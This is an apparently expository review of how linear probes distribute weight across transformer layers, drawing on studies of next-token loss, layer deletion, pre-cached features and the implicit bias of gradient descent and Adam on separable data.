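A 2025 version of the same paper, titled *Echoes of BERT*, concluded that modern models still follow the classical pipeline that Tenney and colleagues found in BERT. In BERT, Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2, parts of speech and dependencies were strongest in early layers, entities and semantic roles in middle layers, and coreference and relations in later layers.

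The version published in July 2026 covers only word identity and inflection, and its abstract no longer mentions the pipeline. Probes read word identity less well in deeper layers, which fits the idea that models work from the surface of a text towards its meaning. But this doesn't show the order in which models handle syntax, entities and coreference. Inflection fits the idea poorly, because a pipeline would resolve it early, whereas probes can read it at almost any depth.

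In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) argue that layer depth may not be the best way to explain how BERT works. Besides layer, their probe, GridLoc, takes into account token position, the stage of the probe's training and the random seed. They found stronger regularities along these dimensions than across layers. If the seed or token position changes the layer where a property seems to be located, then repeated runs are needed to show convincingly that two models have it at the same layer.

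### When the most accurate layer gets no weight

The single-layer results rank layers by how well a probe does on each one alone. A probe that reads all layers together weights each layer by what it adds to the others, so its ranking can be completely different.

Suppose a model has three layers with one number in each, and the label $s$ is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. Layer 1 contains only noise $n$, which has a standard deviation of 1. Layer 2 adds $s$. Layer 3 removes half of $n$ but adds new noise $e$, which has a standard deviation of 0.5. Each hidden state is the previous one plus an update, as in a residual stream.

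| Layer | Hidden state | Accuracy alone | Share in a concatenated probe | Mixing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n$ | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | $n + s$ | 84% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | $0.5n + s + e$ | 92% | 0% | 100% |

Layer 3 is the most accurate by itself, but a concatenated probe can cancel the noise by subtracting layer 1 from layer 2, as in the earlier two-layer example. Any weight on layer 3 would add the noise $e$, so with plenty of data and a weak penalty the probe leaves layer 3 out.

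A probe with mixing weights cannot subtract one layer from another, so the best average puts all the weight on layer 3. In this example, the single-layer ranking predicts where the mixing weights go but fails completely for the concatenated probe. With redundant layers, the ranking could fail for mixing weights as well.

Label-free measures have the same limitation. *Surfing the Activation Wave* notes that the entropy of each layer can help select a single layer but does not directly show which sets of layers work well together, and then computes the entropy of several layers joined into one vector. The equivalent for probes is to fit a probe to several concatenated layers, using the same labels as the single-layer probes, and then retrain it without the layer that scored best alone.

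## What cross-entropy loss does to hidden layers and to the probe

Training a language model with cross-entropy determines what each hidden state contains. The researcher then freezes the model and trains the probe, usually also with cross-entropy, which determines how the probe's weight is divided among the layers given their contents. Either stage could make the weight evenly spread across layers or concentrated in a few.

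### How the model's loss reaches each layer

Alain and Bengio argued that the loss acts directly on the last layer only. In a transformer, the residual stream changes this. The final hidden state $h_L$ equals $h_\ell$ plus everything that later layers add, so the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_\ell} = \left(I + \frac{\partial}{\partial h_\ell}\sum_{k>\ell} g_k\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_L}$$

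The identity matrix $I$ passes the gradient from the final hidden state back to layer $\ell$ unchanged, regardless of the layers in between. The other term comes from the later layers, whose outputs depend on $h_\ell$.

If we ignore the final normalisation, the direct part pushes every layer's output along

$$u_y - \sum_v p_v\, u_v$$

where $u_v$ is the output matrix's row for token $v$, $p_v$ is the probability the model gives that token, and $y$ is the correct token. Suppose the correct token is "Paris" and the model gives 20% to "Paris", 50% to "Rome" and 30% to "Lyon". The push is then $0.8\,u_{\text{Paris}} - 0.5\,u_{\text{Rome}} - 0.3\,u_{\text{Lyon}}$, and layer 3 gets the same push as layer 30. It fades as the model becomes confident in the right answer.

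Training therefore encourages every layer to write information about the next token in a form that the output matrix can use. That favours redundancy across layers, which lets a probe spread its weight over them. But this argument covers only the next token, so we can't use it to predict where a model will represent parts of speech or coreference.

### Does every layer contribute equally?

He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured how well each layer predicts the next token on its own. They replaced each token by its index number in the model's vocabulary and fitted a linear regression from the hidden state to the next token's number. Their prediction residual is the share of the variance that this regression leaves unexplained:

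$$\mathrm{PR}_\ell = \frac{\sum_n (k_n - f_{\ell,n})^2}{\sum_n (k_n - m)^2}$$

Here $k_n$ is the index of the next token in example $n$, $f_{\ell,n}$ is the regression's prediction of $k_n$ from layer $\ell$, and $m$ is the average index.

The models were GPT-1, GPT-2, three generations of Llama, Mistral 7B, three Phi models, and two designs that do without standard attention, RWKV and Mamba. In all of them, each layer reduced the residual by about the same factor:

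$$\mathrm{PR}_\ell \approx \rho^{\,\ell-1}\,\mathrm{PR}_1$$

The correlation between the logarithm of the residual and the layer index was between −0.983 and −1 in every model. For example, if the residual fell to one fifth over 32 layers, $\rho$ would be about 0.95.

When each layer reduces unexplained variance by the same factor, earlier layers remove more of it. In this example, the step from layer 1 to layer 2 removes nearly five times as much as the step from layer 31 to layer 32. He and Su's statement that the model has achieved half of its predictive capability at the middle layer holds only on a logarithmic scale. In absolute terms, the first half of the layers would account for about 69% of the reduction.

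In GPT-1, $\rho$ was about 0.993, so the residual fell by about 7% over the 12 layers. Over that range, an exponential curve and a straight line differ by less than 0.1% of the starting value, so the data for this model can't show whether each layer reduces the residual by the same factor or by the same amount.

The measure is odd because predicting index 5,010 when the answer is 5,000 counts as nearly correct, even if the two tokens are unrelated words. When He and Su shuffled the vocabulary, the residual still tended to fall with depth, but no longer by a constant factor. They suggest that the tokeniser's ordering carries meaning. When they replaced the residual with a standard measure of how well classes separate, that measure also tended to fall with depth, but not by a constant factor.

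They also tried eight text collections and, for each model, reported the one with the strongest correlation. For one version of Mistral 7B Instruct, the correlation ranged from −0.85 to −0.99 across the collections. The general decline in the residual is therefore much better supported than the exact law.

For BERT and RoBERTa, the law did not appear when the regression predicted the next token, but it appeared with some noise when the regression predicted a masked token, as those models do in training. It did not appear in T5, which has a separate encoder and decoder, even on T5's own training task. These results suggest that the objective matters, but T5's architecture differs too.

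He and Su ran the regression on other targets in four next-token models. As depth increased, the hidden state predicted the following tokens better and the current and previous tokens worse. This agrees with *Model Internal Sleuthing*, where probes predicted a word's dictionary form best from early layers. Prediction can gradually improve for one target while gradually worsening for another, so the law gives no reason to expect equal probe weights for every property.

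### Stages of processing

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original top-prediction accuracy. Changes to the first and last layers caused most of the loss, and changes to the middle layers caused little. This is further evidence that layers specialise.

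The first layer was critical in every model. Lad and colleagues regard it as an extension of the embedding, so that removing it gives all later layers input unlike any they received in training. Swapping the last two layers also severely damaged predictions in some models, though GPT-2's predictions stayed largely the same.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already shown much of this. It introduced a method that trains a small linear translator for each layer, so that the model's output matrix can turn an intermediate hidden state into a next-token prediction. The paper also deleted layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

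Combining their own results with earlier work, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Combine word pieces and nearby words | Early attention heads mostly read the preceding few tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features that depend on context | Probe accuracy rises, with little progress towards a prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into likely next tokens | Neurons that promote specific tokens become common from the midpoint |
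| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely tokens | Neurons that suppress tokens become common near the end |

Lad and colleagues' evidence for the second stage includes single-layer linear probes that classify whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Probe accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. They also applied the logit lens, which passes an intermediate hidden state straight through the model's output matrix. The resulting predictions remained highly uncertain until about the midpoint of the model, then began to converge on its final prediction.

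This is compatible with He and Su's finding of steady progress from the first layer, because they fitted a new regression at every layer, while the logit lens uses the output matrix as it is. A hidden state can contain information about the next token along directions that the output matrix does not use. A fitted regression will detect this information, but the logit lens will miss it. Deletion instead measures how much the later layers depend on a layer's output. A layer can contribute as much as its neighbours to the prediction and still be removed with little effect if other layers do similar work.

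Lad and colleagues attribute the robustness of the middle layers partly to the residual stream, which lets several paths contribute to the same output. For a concatenated probe, this would mean many middle layers have nearly interchangeable features. The peak in word-sense accuracy, however, would favour weights concentrated around the middle for that task.

They warn that stage boundaries are approximate, that several stages may occur in one layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. A profile averaged over tokens could therefore look smoother than the processing of any one token.

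### Features that the next token does not need

Training on the next token also produces features that seem useless for predicting it. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by splitting the training signal. For the hidden state at one layer and one position, the gradient of the total loss has three parts:

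- The direct part passes through that hidden state to the prediction of the very next token.
- The pre-cached part passes through it to predictions at later positions, which can read the hidden state by attention.
- The shared part bypasses the hidden state. It still affects it, because the model uses the same parameters at every position.

To compute the parts of the gradient, Rofin and colleagues calculate it once normally and once while treating the chosen hidden state as a constant. The difference between the two is the part that passes through that hidden state.

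The researchers first tested the idea on small transformers with invented tasks. In one task, the first half of a sequence is random, and the second half repeats whichever tokens were most frequent in the first. During the first half, knowing the most frequent token so far doesn't help predict the next one, but linear probes could still recover that most frequent token from a normally trained model. The probes did much worse when the researchers blocked the gradients between positions, used separate parameters for the two halves, or did both.

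A second task required two attention layers to work together. Models without pre-caching could not learn it, because training did not push the first layer to compute what the second layer needed.

The next test used a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Only some squares affect which moves are legal next. Probes recovered the other squares from the hidden states too, but less accurately, and the gap in accuracy grew with depth. Rofin and colleagues retrained the model and added up how much each part of the gradient had moved it towards representing each square. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for these totals.

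| Part of the signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For the irrelevant squares, the direct part is indistinguishable from zero, and the shared part contributes most. The model seems to represent these squares mainly because the same parameters compute representations of squares that matter at other points in the game.

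The results differed for language. On simple children's stories, small models without pre-caching had an average loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for normal models. Their typical probability for the correct token was therefore 3.7% instead of 8.0%. Yet probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both kinds of model. Only a feature for the token's position in the story depended noticeably on pre-caching. Simple syntax helps predict the next word, so the direct signal is enough for the model to learn it.

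Retraining a large model would cost too much, so the researchers removed one feature at a time from the trained Gemma 2 2B and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Features at either extreme of this comparison were more often related to code and formal structure. Because the experiment used only the trained model, it can't show how the features arose.

The decomposition implies that features prepared for future tokens should be easier to read from the middle layers than from the last, though Rofin and colleagues did not test this. No attention head reads the hidden state after the last layer, so the pre-cached signal there is zero, while a state halfway up the model can still influence later positions through every attention layer above it. This difference could contribute to the last-layer specialisation that Skean and colleagues describe.

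The same reasoning separates BERT from next-token models. BERT's masked-token loss applies to about 15% of tokens. At the other 85%, the final hidden state gets no gradient from that loss, which affects it only through parameters shared across positions. Linguistic probes mostly read these unmasked words. In a next-token model, nearly every final hidden state is used to predict the next token. This difference in training objective could change the last layers, but none of these studies connects it to probe weights.

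### Rare tokens and a narrow hidden state

The loss also affects how a layer uses its dimensions. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) followed the OLMo-2 and Pythia models through training. It computed an effective number of directions from the last token's final hidden state across 15,000 texts, using the same entropy formula as Skean and colleagues.

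While the loss fell steadily, this number dropped sharply during the learning-rate warm-up, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again. As it grew, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. Most of the improvement on factual questions from TriviaQA came during the final decrease. Intermediate layers went through the same phases.

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a toy model with one linear feature layer, a linear classifier and cross-entropy loss. Gradient descent learns frequent tokens first, expanding the features to separate them, and learns rare tokens later. If the hidden state has fewer dimensions than there are tokens, the rare tokens have to reuse existing directions. Gradient descent favours directions that are already strong, so variance concentrates in a few of them.

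Unequal token frequencies and too few dimensions for all the tokens were both necessary. When either condition was missing, the features only expanded and levelled off. Real models easily meet both conditions. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, and its 8B version has 4,096 dimensions, about 31 tokens per dimension.

Compression leaves the useful information outside the strongest directions. When Li and colleagues kept only the top ten directions of OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on a science quiz fell from 97% to 15.5%, while removing the top directions had little effect. An L2 penalty still favours strong directions, as it favours layers with a larger scale, so the geometry could affect how a probe weights the dimensions within a layer.

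The effect of cross-entropy loss on the division between layers is less clear. The toy model has only one feature layer, and the results on real models are correlational, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

None of these studies of the model's loss measured how probe weight is divided among layers. The direct gradient, the steady progress in He and Su's regressions and the robust middle layers suggest that layers hold redundant information, which allows the probe's weights to spread out. The stages of processing and the pre-cached signal suggest that some properties peak at particular depths, which favours concentrated weights. Whether either tendency appears in the weights depends on how the probe is trained.

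### Why a probe's loss never settles

A probe's training data are separable if some set of weights classifies every example correctly. No finite weights then minimize cross-entropy, because doubling such a set of weights makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss. The weights can therefore grow without limit, but their direction, meaning their sizes relative to one another, can still settle. The layer shares depend only on that direction.

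Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where the direction ends up. With a small enough step size and any starting point, the weights after $t$ steps of gradient descent are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$, and $\hat{w}$ solves

$$\min_w \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_n\, w \cdot x_n \ge 1 \ \text{ for every example } n$$

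This is the maximum-margin solution, which separates the two classes, labelled $y_n = \pm 1$, by the widest possible gap. It arises because the gradient from a correctly classified example shrinks exponentially as its score grows. An example with a score of 10 has a gradient about 150 times smaller than one with a score of 5, so the hardest examples eventually determine the direction. Soudry and colleagues prove the same result for cross-entropy with more than two classes.

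Gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that reach the required margin, even though the loss has no weight penalty. It therefore distributes weight across redundant layers as an L2 penalty does, splitting it evenly among identical layers and giving more to layers with a larger scale.

The direction converges very slowly to the maximum-margin direction. The distance between them typically falls as $1/\log t$, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss falls much faster, as $1/t$, so it appears to have converged long before the direction has.

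A researcher who stops probe training when the validation loss rises may stop especially early, because the loss can rise while the error rate is still falling. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier whose validation loss rose from 0.55 after 100 passes through the data to 1.18 after 4,000, while its error rate fell from 10.4% to 8.9%. Two researchers with different stopping rules could therefore report different layer profiles for the same model.

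### 131,072 weights and 3,000 examples

A concatenated probe on 32 layers of 4,096 dimensions has 131,072 weights. With 3,000 training examples, the data are almost certainly separable. If the input vectors are linearly independent, some set of weights fits any labels, including random ones. Even a single layer has enough dimensions for this.

The maximum-margin weights are always a weighted sum of training examples. The part that belongs to layer $\ell$ is

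$$w_\ell = \sum_n \alpha_n\, y_n\, h_\ell(x_n)$$

where $\alpha_n \ge 0$ is larger for examples that are harder to separate and zero for those far from the boundary. The same form holds for a probe with an L2 penalty. The coefficients $\alpha_n$ are common to all layers, so no layer can drop out unless its hidden states happen to cancel in this sum.

That makes the weights spread even when the information does not. Suppose only one of the 32 layers carries any signal about the label, and the other 31 contain independent random noise. After standardising, the two class averages in the informative layer are 4 standard deviations apart along some direction, so an ideal classifier would be right 97.7% of the time. With so many dimensions, nearly all examples are about equally hard to separate and the $\alpha_n$ are nearly equal. The squared length of each layer's weights is then proportional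 to

$$\frac{4096}{3000} \approx 1.37 \quad \text{for a noise layer,} \qquad 4 + 1.37 = 5.37 \quad \text{for the informative layer}$$

The informative layer gets 11% of the total squared weight and each noise layer gets 2.9%, so the effective number of layers is about 30. The shares would be even more equal if they were based on absolute weights.

This probe would be right on only about 72% of new examples, because the noise layers add random contributions to its score. By contrast, Bakker and Louizos's all-layer probes on real models stayed within about a point of single-layer probes on average, despite having only a few hundred training examples. So the layers of real models are much closer to redundant copies than to noise, and a flat profile in such a probe is more likely to reflect redundancy.

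### Adam and other training methods

Soudry and colleagues stress that their result is specific to gradient descent. When they trained on a small dataset with Adam, which many researchers use to train probes, the weights had not reached the maximum-margin solution after two million passes through the data.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proved that Adam tends towards the widest margin for a given size of the largest weight, rather than for a given sum of squared weights. Making the other weights smaller than the largest has no advantage, so most of them grow to the same size.

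In the concatenated probe, at least 97.7% of the weights must have the same absolute value. Finding this solution is a linear programme with 131,073 unknowns, the weights plus the margin. Its optimum lies at a corner, where at least 131,073 constraints hold exactly. At most 3,000 of these can come from the examples, so at least 128,073 must come from weights with the same absolute value. Even if all the other weights were zero and in the same layer, the probe would have more than 31 effective layers, so its profile would be flat whatever the model's layers contained.

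An L1 penalty has the opposite effect. Soudry and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, as the strength of an L1 penalty approaches zero, the probe tends to the widest margin for a given sum of absolute weights. By the same counting argument, there is then a solution with at most 3,000 non-zero weights. The table compares the three cases for the two-layer example in which layer 2 is three times layer 1.

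| Training method | What the largest margin is relative to | Weights on layers 1 and 2 | Concatenated probe, 3,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, or a vanishing L2 penalty | Sum of squared weights | 0.1 and 0.3 | Weight in every layer |
| Adam, in the idealised limit | Largest weight | 0.25 and 0.25 | At least 128,073 weights of equal size |
| Vanishing L1 penalty | Sum of absolute weights | 0 and 0.33 | At most 3,000 non-zero weights |

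A small number of non-zero weights can still be spread across every layer, since 3,000 would be enough for about 94 per layer. Which weights stay non-zero can also be arbitrary, as in Kempe and Rosenberg's example with correlated features.

The theorem about Adam assumes that its stability constant, a small number that prevents division by zero, is negligible. PyTorch sets it to $10^{-8}$ by default. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that with any positive constant, Adam eventually converges to the solution that gradient descent finds. But that takes far longer than ordinary probe training.

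If the learning rate decays as one over the square root of the step number, Adam's updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/10^{-8})^2 \approx 340$. By then the weights are large, so later updates barely change their direction. Reaching the gradient-descent solution takes a number of steps that grows as a power of $10^8$.

The solution Adam reaches can also depend on batch size. In experiments on random data, *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) found that Adam with one example per batch ended closer to the gradient-descent solution. All of these results concern linear probes with a separate weight for every input. They do not carry over directly to mixing weights, whose training problem is non-convex.

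Training a probe on shuffled labels can help separate the effects of the training method from the information in the model. A concatenated probe with 3,000 examples will fit random labels perfectly, and its layer profile will then depend on the activations, the optimiser and the penalty, but not on the property. In the example with one informative layer, shuffling the labels would lower that layer's share of the squared weight from 11% to about 3%, the same as every other layer's. A researcher who saw only the real profile would count 30 effective layers and conclude that the information is spread out. Comparing it with the shuffled profile would identify the one layer that has the information.
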